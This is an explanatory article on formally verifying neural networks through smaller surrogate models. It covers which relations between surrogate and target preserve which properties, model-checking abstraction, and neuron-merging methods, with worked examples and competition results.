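# Verifying a small surrogate model in place of a large one: assumptions and limits

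## The argument from a small model to a large one

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network behaves in a stated way on every input in a stated set. Engineers want such proofs for networks that advise pilots or screen software for malware, where a good average score is not enough. But the computation required can grow so fast with the size of the network that the largest models in use, including language models, are far too large to verify. One proposed solution is to prove the property for a small model (the *surrogate*) that imitates the large one (the *target*), and then apply the result to the target. Whether a proof about the surrogate supports any conclusion about the target depends on how the two are connected.

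### What a verifier does

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Each node takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

People can specify narrow *properties* of an image classifier, but not what it would mean for the classifier to be fully correct. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls that goal unrealistic, since people use deep learning for tasks like recognising cats or translating Hindi because they have no mathematical definition of them. The best-studied property is robustness, which requires that small changes to the input do not change the decision. Safety properties rule out particular bad outputs,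 and consistency properties rule out impossible combinations, such as a vision system reporting that A lies on B, B on C and C on A.

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of inputs (the *domain*), and a property that the outputs should have. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reserves "verification" for techniques whose results carry a provable guarantee. The strongest of these techniques either confirm that the property holds or return a *counterexample*, an input that violates it. Testing also looks for counterexamples, but finding none proves nothing about the untested inputs.

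A tiny network shows the mechanics. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, work through one with a single input x, two hidden nodes and an output y:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The solver checks whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and corrects values that violate a constraint. Since y must be at least 0.5, the solver raises both y and h₁ to 0.5, which keeps the sum correct. But h₁ no longer matches the input to its ReLU, so the solver raises that input to 0.5, which forces x to 0.5. The input to the other ReLU becomes −0.5, h₂ stays at 0, and all the constraints hold. The solver reports SAT (satisfiable) and returns x = 0.5.

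The same method can prove a property by searching for a violation and finding none. To prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1, the solver searches for an x in that range with y greater than 1. Each ReLU is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns 0), which makes four combinations, and the network is linear within each. When only h₁ is active, y = x, and when only h₂ is active, y = −x. The other two combinations occur only at x = 0, where y is 0. None of the four allows a y above 1, so the solver returns UNSAT, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

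An UNSAT answer is needed to prove a *universal* claim, such as "every input in the domain gives an output of at most 1". A SAT answer can prove an *existential* claim, such as "some input in the domain gives an output above 0.5", because a single input is enough.

### Why size defeats it

Four combinations are no trouble, but a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ of them. Katz and colleagues also proved that no clever reorganisation is likely to remove the problem in general, because deciding whether a ReLU network can satisfy linear constraints on its inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Their proof builds a network out of any formula in 3-SAT, a classic hard problem in which one must find true-or-false values satisfying many three-part clauses at once. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the parts of a clause, each 0 or 1, a single ReLU computes

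1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which is 1 when at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. Add up the results for all clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and most computer scientists believe that nothing can.

This is a worst-case result, and real networks are often easier to verify. Reluplex delays case splits until they are unavoidable. Katz and colleagues tried it on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It worked, but slowly. Checking that the "clear of conflict" score never exceeds a fixed threshold when an intruder is distant and much slower took about four and a half days of computing over the 41 networks where the solver finished, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

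That was 2017. Since 2020 the field has measured itself in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which runs all tools on hardware of equal cost. It has grown quickly: Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 16 benchmarks in the main track, and a year later there were 24. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools now settle all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, computes guaranteed bounds on what each layer can output and splits the problem into cases where the bounds are too loose. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Some of its results:

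| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| TinyImageNet, image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-100, image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its 18 properties let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, yet they are the hardest row in the table because attention involves operations that are harder to analyze than ReLU. (One tool, ACT, claimed to solve all 200 transformer problems. But the benchmark's designers had filtered out nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so wrong "holds"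 answers would go unnoticed there, and ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks.) The percentages are also weak evidence about ordinary images, since for the last three rows the designers removed the cases that a basic method could already prove.

Image classifiers trained to be easy to verify give a fairer picture of routine work. α,β-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness problems, about 5%, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. But each problem covers only one image and pixel changes of at most 8/255. In the cersyve benchmark, where the property must hold over an entire state space, the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs. The tools are good and getting better, but most of what they prove about larger networks applies only near particular inputs.

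### Where small models come from

Machine-learning engineers already shrink models all the time, to save memory and electricity, and their methods are the obvious supply of surrogates.

*Distillation* trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student can have any architecture, including one chosen to suit a verifier. Training reduces the average difference between their outputs on a sample of inputs, but it does not bound the difference at any input outside the sample.

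*Pruning* deletes the weights or neurons that seem to contribute least to the large network, usually with some retraining afterward. Deleting whole neurons reduces the number of case splits the verifier has to make, but deleting scattered weights may leave every ReLU in place.

*Quantization* keeps the architecture but stores the numbers less precisely, for instance as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This makes the file smaller but may not make the network easier to verify. An extreme case is a VNN-COMP benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with nearly all weights reduced to +1 or −1. In 2026, the best tool found counterexamples for 36 of the benchmark's 45 properties, and no tool proved any of them.

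All of these methods produce a model that performs about as well as the original on average over the test data, but verification concerns behavior on individual inputs.

### Three premises

Spelled out, the argument from surrogate to target runs like this:

1. The surrogate has the property on the domain.
2. A stated relation, the *link*, holds between the surrogate and the target on that domain.
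3. The link preserves the property: whenever two models stand in that relation and the surrogate has the property, so does the target.

Therefore the target has the property.

The verifier establishes the statement about the surrogate. Preservation is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on the particular models, so it can be proved once for each kind of link and property. The link is the difficult part because it is a factual claim about two specific networks, one of which is too big to verify.

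It is tempting to let a good proof about the surrogate stand in for the rest, but the target does not even occur in that statement. Take the little network from above as the surrogate, s(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), and let the property be that the output stays at or below 1.2 for x between −1 and 1. The surrogate passes easily, since it never exceeds 1. Now let the target be

t(x) = s(x) + 40 · max(0, x − 0.95).

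The surrogate s and the target t agree exactly from −1 up to 0.95, which is 97.5% of the domain. Twenty random test inputs would miss the disagreement about 60% of the time. At x = 1, however, t outputs 3, so the conclusion about t is false even though the proof about s is correct.

Now suppose someone has established a link by showing that the outputs of the surrogate and the target never differ by more than 0.1 on the domain. Then the target's output is at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, and the property carries over. Nobody could show this for the t above, because the two outputs differ by 2 at x = 1, and trying to establish the link would have exposed the problem.

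The ACAS Xu networks take up less than 3 megabytes and stand in for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Katz and colleagues checked whether one of the networks would always either repeat its previous advice or report no conflict when that advice was "weak left" and the vertical separation was large. The solver found an input where the network did neither and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already given signs of this discrepancy. At that input, the table's behavior is not evidence about the network's, or vice versa.

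Two of the 2026 benchmarks use a simplified model, but only the second checks how closely it matches the original. The first tests whether a neural controller keeps a quadrotor stable. Its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, which suits the verification tools. Two tools settled all 80 problems, but their verdicts apply to the approximate quadrotor, and the benchmark doesn't test the size of the approximation error. The second benchmark concerns a neural network controller that taxis an aircraft, for which the designers had built a simpler model out of linear pieces. The verifier must check whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the linear prediction everywhere in the region where that piece applies. It did in 59 of 60 cases. In the remaining case, any result that relies on that margin does not transfer to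 the network.

A milder version of the gap exists even without a surrogate. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network computes with rounding. Ladner and colleagues note that an input very close to the boundary of a property can therefore fall on either side of it, depending on the software that runs the network. An UNSAT verdict can also be wrong because verifiers themselves have bugs. Ladner and colleagues describe a longer-term goal of having tools produce a checkable proof with every UNSAT verdict.

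The link between the surrogate and the target is usually itself a universal claim about both networks, so proving it takes additional computation. Katz and colleagues faced a related difficulty with global robustness, the requirement that *any* two nearby inputs get similar outputs. They had to encode two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and they succeeded only on small networks. Using a surrogate saves computation only if verifying it and proving the link together take less computation than verifying the target directly.

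Existential claims depend much less on the link between the surrogate and the target. If the verifier finds an input on which the surrogate misbehaves, anyone who can run the target can check whether the target misbehaves on it too. If it doesn't, the counterexample was *spurious*, and little is lost. A universal claim can't be confirmed by trying a single input, and a wrongly transferred proof looks exactly like a sound one. For this reason, some surrogates are deliberately designed to allow everything the target can do and more. Their false alarms are easy to dismiss, and their proofs carry over to the target.

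## Which relations between two models preserve which properties

Preservation is the only one of the three premises that can be checked without a computer. Once the relation between the two models and the property both have exact definitions, a few lines of algebra usually show whether a proof about the surrogate carries over to the large model.

*MUC-G4* (2025), which introduces a method for re-verifying networks after compression, uses the standard form of a property, in which every input that satisfies a condition P gives an output that satisfies a condition Q. The domain is the set of inputs that satisfy P. This form does not refer to weights or layers, so a link between the surrogate and the target only has to constrain the target's outputs on the domain. Below, s(x) is the surrogate's output and t(x) is the target's.

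### Five candidate links

The strictest relation is *identity on the domain*: s(x) = t(x) for every x in the domain. Every property in the standard form that holds for s also holds for t, because the two models are the same function on that domain. A much smaller model will rarely match a large one exactly over a continuous range of inputs, but on a finite list one can compare the two models' outputs for every input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does this for circuits, which are small working parts of a transformer. When a circuit is too complicated to give to a solver, the method checks a simpler surrogate against the circuit's outputs on every input, then checks a short symbolic program against the surrogate. If both checks cover all of the same domain, the program gives the same outputs as the circuit there. The checks don't support claims about the circuit's inner workings,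 because two models can compute identical outputs in different ways.

*ε-equivalence* requires the outputs to be close rather than equal. For every input x in the domain and every output i,

|tᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x)| ≤ ε.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) also defines it for other ways of measuring distance. The version here limits the largest difference in any single output.

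*Top-1 equivalence* applies to classifiers, which give each class a score and choose the class with the highest. Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent if they choose the same class at every input in the domain. Their scores may still differ greatly, since multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its choices. Scores can also be very close while the choices differ. If the surrogate gives "cat" 0.51 and "dog" 0.49, and the target gives them 0.49 and 0.51, each score differs by only 0.02, but the models choose different classes. Because neither top-1 equivalence nor closeness of scores implies the other, Teuber and colleagues stress that people have to pick the right one for their purpose.

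An *over-approximation* allows everything the target does and possibly more. In the simplest case it is a one-sided bound, a function u with t(x) ≤ u(x) on the whole domain. More generally, for each input the surrogate returns a set of allowed outputs, such as an interval, that must contain the target's output.

*Agreement on most inputs* means that s(x) = t(x) except on a set of inputs with probability at most η under a stated distribution. For classifiers, it may be enough that the two models choose the same class.

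### The 2ε margin

Suppose the surrogate and the target are ε-equivalent, and at some input x the surrogate chooses class c. Its margin m is the gap between the score of c and the next highest score. Compare c with any other class j. At worst, the target's score for c is lower than the surrogate's by ε, and its score for j is higher by ε:

t_c(x) − t_j(x) ≥ (s_c(x) − ε) − (s_j(x) + ε) ≥ m − 2ε.

If m is greater than 2ε, the right-hand side is positive for every j, and the target chooses c too.

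Suppose ε = 0.3, and the surrogate gives "stop sign" a score of 2.0 and the runner-up 1.2. The margin is 0.8, which is more than 2ε = 0.6. The target's score for "stop sign" is then at least 1.7 and its score for the runner-up at most 1.5, so it also chooses "stop sign". If the surrogate's scores are instead 2.0 and 1.5, the margin is only 0.5. A target with scores of 1.7 and 1.8 is still within 0.3 of the surrogate on both, but it chooses the other class. The real target may well agree with the surrogate here, but ε-equivalence alone can't guarantee it.

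*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves this result for a pruned network and its original, and adds a converse. If the pruned network gets some input in the region wrong by a margin of at least 2ε, the original is not robust there either. With ε = 0.3, the original is robust if the pruned network's worst-case margin is above 0.6, and not robust if that margin is −0.6 or lower. A margin in between doesn't determine whether the original is robust. The theorem takes the error bound ε as given. The bound has to be established separately and hold for every perturbed input in the region, so measuring the error only at the unperturbed image isn't enough.

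The same calculation covers any property that limits a weighted sum of outputs. If a verifier proves that a₁s₁(x) + … + aₙsₙ(x) ≤ b on the domain, then the same sum for the target is at most

b + ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

A limit on a single output therefore loosens by ε, as in the earlier example with an error of 0.1. A limit on the gap between two scores, which has weights 1 and −1, loosens by 2ε. A limit on the average of ten outputs loosens by only ε, because the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole list of differences, two scores can't both be off by the full ε, and a gap moves by at most √2·ε. For ε = 0.3, that is about 0.42 instead of 0.6.

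This is useful only if ε is small compared with the margins. In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) proved ε-equivalence with ε = 0.05 for pairs of ACAS Xu networks, so a surrogate would need a margin above 0.1 to use the result. For one pair of small digit classifiers, they proved ε = 15, which would require a margin above 30. *DeepAbstract* (2020), which shrinks a network by merging neurons, derives an error bound for the smaller network but warns that the bound may be too coarse to guarantee anything meaningful.

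A classifier's confidence can also give a lower bound on its margin. Many classifiers use the softmax function to turn their scores into confidences that add up to 100%, with the confidence in each class proportional to e raised to its score. If one class has a confidence of at least δ, all the others together have at most 1 − δ, so its score exceeds each of theirs by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)). For δ = 65%, that difference is 0.62. With ε = 0.3, the target therefore makes the same choice as the surrogate wherever the surrogate is at least 65% confident.

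Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker relation, *δ-top-1 equivalence*, which requires the two networks to choose the same class only where one of them, the reference, is at least δ confident. They propose it because full top-1 equivalence is typically impossible to prove over large parts of the input space, since pruning a network always changes some of its decisions. What a proof about the surrogate shows about the target depends on which network is the reference. If the surrogate is the reference, a proof that it chooses class c with confidence of at least δ throughout a region shows that the target also chooses c there. If the target is the reference, as when engineers check a pruned copy against a trusted original, the same proof shows only that the target never chooses another class with confidence of at least δ in that region. It may still choose one with lower confidence.

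### Robustness, slope and order

Local robustness, which concerns small changes to one given input, transfers from an ε-equivalent surrogate to the target if the surrogate's margin exceeds 2ε throughout the region around that input. If ε is 0.3, the verifier must check that "stop sign" leads by more than 0.6 for every small change of the pixels, which is harder than checking that it always has the highest score. A surrogate with a margin of 0.8 on the original image and 0.5 on the worst altered one is robust, but the target may not be. Verification tools can handle the stricter check because it is still a linear condition on the outputs, but fewer surrogates will pass.

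Top-1 equivalence over the region transfers local robustness, and any other property that concerns only the chosen class, without requiring a margin. It does not transfer properties of the score sizes, the confidence or the second choice, and it does not bound the target's margin. Engineers who later round the target's weights to save memory therefore cannot use it to extend the margin result to the rounded version. With ε-equivalence they can, because if the surrogate is within ε₁ of the target and the target is within ε₂ of its rounded version, a surrogate margin above 2(ε₁ + ε₂) guarantees local robustness for both.

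Some properties have a condition that depends on the model. Teuber and colleagues describe a form of global robustness in which every input that the network classifies with high confidence must keep its class under noise. Replacing the target with a surrogate changes which inputs count as high-confidence. Suppose the property covers every input at which the target's top score leads by at least 2. With ε = 0.3, the surrogate's lead at such an input may be as low as 1.4. The verifier therefore has to allow for the error in both the condition and the conclusion, by checking every input at which the surrogate leads by at least 1.4 and showing that each keeps its class under noise by a margin above 0.6.

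Slope is a different matter, because close outputs put no limit on it. Let

s(x) = 0 and t(x) = ε · sin(x/ε²).

The target never leaves the band between −ε and ε, so the two are ε-equivalent for all x. But the slope of t is (1/ε) · cos(x/ε²), which reaches 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the outputs never differ by more than 0.01, while the surrogate's slope is 0 and the target's gets as high as 100. Making ε smaller makes this worse. Nor does it take a sine wave. The ReLU network

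t(x) = (1/ε) · (max(0, x) − max(0, x − ε²))

rises from 0 to ε over a stretch of length ε², with slope 1/ε, and is flat everywhere else.

So if a verifier proves that the surrogate's output never changes faster than L per unit of input, the target may still break that limit. What does follow, for any two inputs a and b, is

|t(a) − t(b)| ≤ L · |a − b| + 2ε.

The extra 2ε is a small part of the bound when inputs are far apart, but nearly all of it when they are very close together. The bound is still enough for global robustness with fixed tolerances. For example, if any two inputs within 0.1 of each other get surrogate outputs within 0.5 of each other, and ε = 0.3, then their target outputs are within 0.5 + 2(0.3) = 1.1 of each other.

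Close outputs don't guarantee that monotonicity carries over either. A bank might require that a credit score never go down when income goes up. The surrogate s(x) = x always increases, but t(x) = x + ε · sin(x/ε²) stays within ε of it and, for any ε below 1, decreases in places. The target is certain to order two inputs as the surrogate does only if the surrogate's outputs for them differ by more than 2ε. Transferring a slope limit or exact monotonicity requires comparing the two models' slopes. If the slopes never differ by more than 0.1, a limit of 2 on the surrogate's slope gives a limit of 2.1 on the target's.

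### "For all" and "there exists"

An over-approximation needs no margin. If t(x) ≤ u(x) on the domain and the verifier proves that u(x) never exceeds 1.2, then t(x) never exceeds 1.2, however loose the bound u is. For classifiers, a lower bound on the score of c only has to stay above the upper bounds on all other scores. ε-equivalence also gives an over-approximation, since the interval from s(x) − ε to s(x) + ε always contains t(x). Requiring a margin is the same as checking the property on that whole interval.

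The theory behind this was developed before its use on neural networks, in model checking, which verifies programs and circuits by exploring all the states they can reach. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) describes a method for verifying large systems, including a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. The method sorts the states into groups and treats each group as a single state of a smaller, abstract system. The abstract system can step from one group to another whenever some state in the first can step to some state in the second.

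For example, a countdown timer counts 3, 2, 1, 0 and then stays at 0. Grouping 3, 2 and 1 into one state called "positive" gives an abstract timer. It can go from positive to positive (because 3 goes to 2), from positive to zero (because 1 goes to 0), and from zero to zero. Every run of the real timer is also a run of the abstract one, but the abstract timer also has a run in which it stays positive forever.

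On every run of the abstract timer, once the timer reaches zero it stays there. The same is true of the real timer, because all of its runs are also runs of the abstract timer. "Some run never reaches zero" is true of the abstract timer only because of the additional run, and it is false of the real timer. The additional run can also cause a false alarm, since "every run reaches zero" fails on the abstract timer but holds on the real one.

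Clarke and colleagues prove the general version for a standard logic of program behavior. If a formula is only about what holds on all runs and is true in the abstract system, it is also true in the original. If such a formula is false in the abstract system, it may be true or false in the original. A claim that some run exists may be true in the abstract system but false in the original. The same is true of freedom from deadlock, which means that the system can always take some next step, because the steps that abstraction adds can hide a deadlock. The abstract proof therefore has to establish the stronger property that the system makes progress on every run. One of the three authors remarks in a footnote that people should want this stronger property anyway, because a system that will do something useful is preferable to one that might.

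A stricter kind of abstraction preserves both truth and falsehood. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes this strong preservation from the weak, one-way kind, and shows how to refine an abstraction that is too coarse. In the experience of Clarke and colleagues, requiring strong preservation leaves very little room for simplification. In the timer example, the only way to remove the endless run is to split "positive" back into 3, 2 and 1, so the abstraction no longer simplifies anything.

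An over-approximation can also verify only properties that depend on the information it keeps. To verify a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers, Clarke and colleagues represented most of the numbers only by their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32. Together these five remainders determine any 16-bit result, since the product of the divisors, 110,880, is larger than 2¹⁶. The check took just under 30 minutes, while a direct check was infeasible. But the specification allowed the circuit to report an overflow instead of a result, so a circuit that reported an overflow every time would have passed. The remainders could not rule this out because they carry no information about size, so the researchers made a second abstraction that kept only the number of binary digits in each value. If the two factors have a total of 16 digits or fewer, the circuit must not report an overflow,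 and if they have 18 or more, it must. If they have exactly 17, the digit counts don't determine whether it should.

The same logic applies to a target neural network whose surrogate returns an interval of allowed outputs for each input. If every allowed output on the domain is at most 1.2, every output of the target is too. But if some allowed output is above 0.5, the target may never produce it. The claim that some output is above 0.5 transfers to the target only if all the allowed outputs at some input are above 0.5, because the target's output has to be one of them.

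Without a proven link between the two models, a counterexample found on the surrogate can still be checked on the original, but a proof about the surrogate does not carry over. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examines simplified, "frozen" versions of eight networks that predict the solutions of physical equations. The frozen versions were neither over-approximations of the originals nor within a known distance of them. A solver proved that the predicted quantities stay positive for all eight frozen networks. For four, it also found an input on which the predicted mass increased by more than the tolerance of 0.05. When the researchers ran these four inputs on the original networks, three produced real violations, with increases between 0.25 and 0.63, and one was spurious, with an increase of only 0.02. They had no comparable check for the positivity proofs. The original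 networks showed no positivity violations on the test set, but the paper states that the proofs certify only the frozen versions.

### Where the link holds

If a property of the surrogate is proved on one domain and the surrogate's relation to the target is established on another, the conclusion about the target holds only where the two domains overlap. For example, if the surrogate has been proved to match the target only in neighborhoods of the test images, then proving that the surrogate behaves well on every possible image shows nothing about the target outside those neighborhoods.

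Two models can disagree freely on inputs that the link between them doesn't cover. In their 2021 experiments, Teuber and colleagues used nine pairs of networks, each made up of an original and a retrained or smaller copy. The copies were trained to match their originals in some parts of the input space, and the researchers proved each pair equivalent on such a part. They then drew random inputs from elsewhere and, for each pair, collected 100 on which the two networks gave different outputs.

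Agreement on most inputs leaves exceptions inside the domain too, in unknown places. If the models disagree on at most a share η of inputs and the surrogate violates a property on a share κ, the target violates it on at most κ + η. The earlier target with the steep ramp differed from its surrogate on only 2.5% of the range from −1 to 1, so it could break the limit of 1.2 on at most that share, and it does so on about 2.2%, at every x above roughly 0.956. That may be acceptable if occasional failures are tolerable, but the figure assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the range, and an adversary who chooses x can make the target fail every time. The guarantee is weaker still for local robustness, because the neighborhood of a single image takes up a tiny share of all inputs and may consist entirely of exceptions.

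For each link, the table shows when a property of the surrogate also holds for the target, assuming the verifier and the link cover the same domain.

| Link | Output stays at or below b | Same class throughout a region | Slope limit, monotonicity | "Some input has this output" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a continuous domain | Yes |
| ε-equivalence | If the surrogate stays at or below b − ε | If the surrogate's margin is above 2ε throughout | No, only with 2ε of slack | If the surrogate's example has enough margin |
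| Top-1 equivalence | No | Yes | No | Only for the chosen class |
| Over-approximation | If all allowed outputs do | If all allowed outputs give that class | No | Only if all allowed outputs at that input qualify |
| Agreement on all but a share η | Except on a share η | Except on a share η, which may include the whole region | No | If it holds for more than a share η of the surrogate's inputs |

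## Surrogates built to over-approximate the target

If every step in building a surrogate can only raise the output, the surrogate's output is never below the target's on any input. Any upper bound proved for the surrogate then also holds for the target, without anyone having to compare the two finished networks.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, over-approximate ReLU networks by merging neurons. Their method requires a network with a single output y and a property of the form "y never exceeds c". Many other properties can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. For example, to check that no class ever outscores "cat", one can add a neuron for each other class that computes max(0, that class's score − the score of "cat"), and let y be the sum of these neurons. Then y exceeds 0 exactly when some class outscores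 "cat".

### Sorting the neurons

Merging neurons safely requires knowing whether raising a neuron's value raises or lowers the output. In a trained network, it often does both, through different paths. Suppose a hidden neuron h feeds two neurons in the next layer, p with weight 2 and q with weight 4, and the output is p − q. If p and q are both active, raising h by 1 raises the output by 2 through p and lowers it by 4 through q.

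The solution is to split h into two copies with the same incoming weights. One copy feeds only p and the other feeds only q. Both copies always have the value that h had, so the output doesn't change. Increasing the first copy's value can only increase the output, so Elboher and colleagues label it *inc*. Decreasing the second copy's value can only increase the output, so they label it *dec*.

The method works backward from the output because a neuron's type depends on the types of the neurons it feeds. It also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones, which makes four categories. A neuron may need a copy in each category, so the network can grow to as much as four times its original size before any merging begins.

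### Merging two neurons

Two neurons j and k can be merged if they are in the same hidden layer and the same category. For inc neurons, the new neuron m gets these weights:

- from each neuron p in the layer before: w(p, m) = max(w(p, j), w(p, k))
- to each neuron q in the layer after: w(m, q) = w(j, q) + w(k, q)

For dec neurons, the rule takes the minimum of the incoming weights instead of the maximum. The outgoing weights are still added.

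The inc case shows why the output can't fall. The values coming in from the previous layer have passed through a ReLU, so they are never negative. (The network's own inputs may be negative, but one can shift their range to start at 0 and correct the constants in the first layer.) Larger weights on non-negative values give a larger sum, so m is at least as large as both j and k. If j and k sent a·j + b·k to a neuron in the next layer, m now sends (a + b)·m. For positive a and b, this is at least as much as before. For negative a and b, it is at most as much, but negative edges lead only to dec neurons, and lowering those raises the output.

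In an example from the paper, three neurons receive x₁ and x₂ with weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). Merging the first two gives a neuron with weights (4, −1), and merging in the third leaves those weights unchanged. The outgoing weights add up to 12, so the merged neuron contributes 12 · max(0, 4x₁ − x₂).

The merged neuron can have a larger value than any of the neurons it replaces, because it takes the highest weight for each input separately. If one neuron has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), both have the value 1 when x₁ = x₂ = 1. The merged neuron has weights (1, 1), so its value is 2.

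Merging can continue until each hidden layer has at most four neurons, one per category. The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers with 300 neurons in total. Splitting increases that number to as many as 1,200, and full merging reduces it to at most 24.

### A false alarm and its repair

A network this small is quick to verify, but it may overestimate the output by too much. Elboher and colleagues give an example in which the target outputs 3 on some input and the merged network outputs 5. If the task is to prove that the output never exceeds 10, the merged network is accurate enough. If the limit is 4, it produces a spurious counterexample.

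Three hidden neurons are enough to reproduce these numbers. Let the input x lie between 0 and 1:

| Neuron | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Contribution at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| v₂ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v₃ | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

At x = 1, the target outputs 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3. Merging all three neurons gives one neuron with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 2.5, which outputs 5. A verifier searching the merged network for an output above 4 may return x = 1. Running the target on x = 1 gives 3, so this is a false alarm.

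To repair the surrogate, we take v₁ back out of the merged neuron. The surrogate now has two hidden neurons: v₁, and a merged version of v₂ and v₃ with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 1.5. Its maximum output on the domain is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5, at x = 1. The verifier returns UNSAT, which proves that the target never exceeds 4.

Taking out v₃ instead would have given 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 and left the false alarm in place. To choose a neuron, the method multiplies how much merging changed each incoming weight by how much it changed the neuron's value on the false counterexample. Here v₁ scores 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, v₃ scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and v₂ scores 0, so the method picks v₁.

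This loop of merging, verifying and splitting is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* and comes from model checking. It always ends if the verifier does, because each round either settles the question or undoes some of the merging. Once all the merging is undone, the network computes exactly what the target computes, so no false alarm is possible.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues combined their method with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and compared the combination with Marabou alone on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each problem had a 20-hour time limit. The first row of the table covers two properties from the original ACAS Xu list, and the second covers robustness around 20 inputs per network.

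| Problems | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time where both succeeded | Average size of final surrogate (original: 310) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s alone, 1,045 s with merging | 385 |
| 900 robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s alone, 0.026 s with merging | 104.4 |

Merging clearly improved verification of the safety properties, but the average surrogate that settled them was larger than the original network because the method starts by splitting neurons. The researchers suggest that these surrogates were still easier to verify because many of their neurons remained merged. On robustness, merging made the typical problem hundreds of times faster to solve, but it left unsolved 88 problems that Marabou solved without merging.

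The robustness problems also suited a loose surrogate. The researchers picked inputs where the best advice was far ahead of the second best, and checked only whether the second best could overtake it. A gap that wide leaves room for a large overestimate.

Merging as far as possible and then repairing was almost always faster than stopping as soon as the surrogate violated the property on one of a set of sample inputs. This surprised the researchers, who had expected stopping early to be better. Merging fully was perhaps faster because Marabou solves the very coarse networks so easily that extra rounds add little time.

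### Smaller losses per step

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, found that sorting by sign is unnecessary. Two categories, inc and dec, are enough, so the preparation at most doubles the network instead of quadrupling it.

They also added a second way to remove a neuron. *Freezing* replaces an inc neuron with a constant, the highest value it can reach on the domain, and a dec neuron with its lowest value. The constant then moves into the next layer and the neuron disappears. In one of their examples, the original network outputs 5 on a certain input. Merging two neurons raises this to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7. Their tool, NARv, estimates the loss from each option and chooses the one with the smaller loss. A surrogate with frozen neurons is valid only on the domain used to compute the bounds.

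With two operations, the order of repairs matters, as it already does for merges in neighboring layers. Suppose v₁ feeds only v₃ and v₂ feeds only v₄, each with weight 1. Merging v₁ with v₂ and then v₃ with v₄ gives a connection of weight 1. In the opposite order, v₁ and v₂ each get a connection of weight 1 to the merged v₃ and v₄, and merging v₁ with v₂ adds these weights to give 2. Undoing steps in the wrong order can therefore produce a network that no longer over-approximates the target. NARv records which steps depend on which and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it.

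Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 900 robustness problems for each of four sizes of input change, with a one-hour limit. The table shows the 2019 method with full initial merging. Surrogate sizes are the average number of hidden neurons over solved problems. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

| Largest input change | Solved, 2019 method | Size of surrogate | Solved, NARv | Size of surrogate |
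|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 884 | 828 | 888 | 271 |
| 0.02 | 731 | 824 | 881 | 210 |
| 0.03 | 368 | 784 | 893 | 212 |
| 0.04 | 233 | 684 | 886 | 229 |

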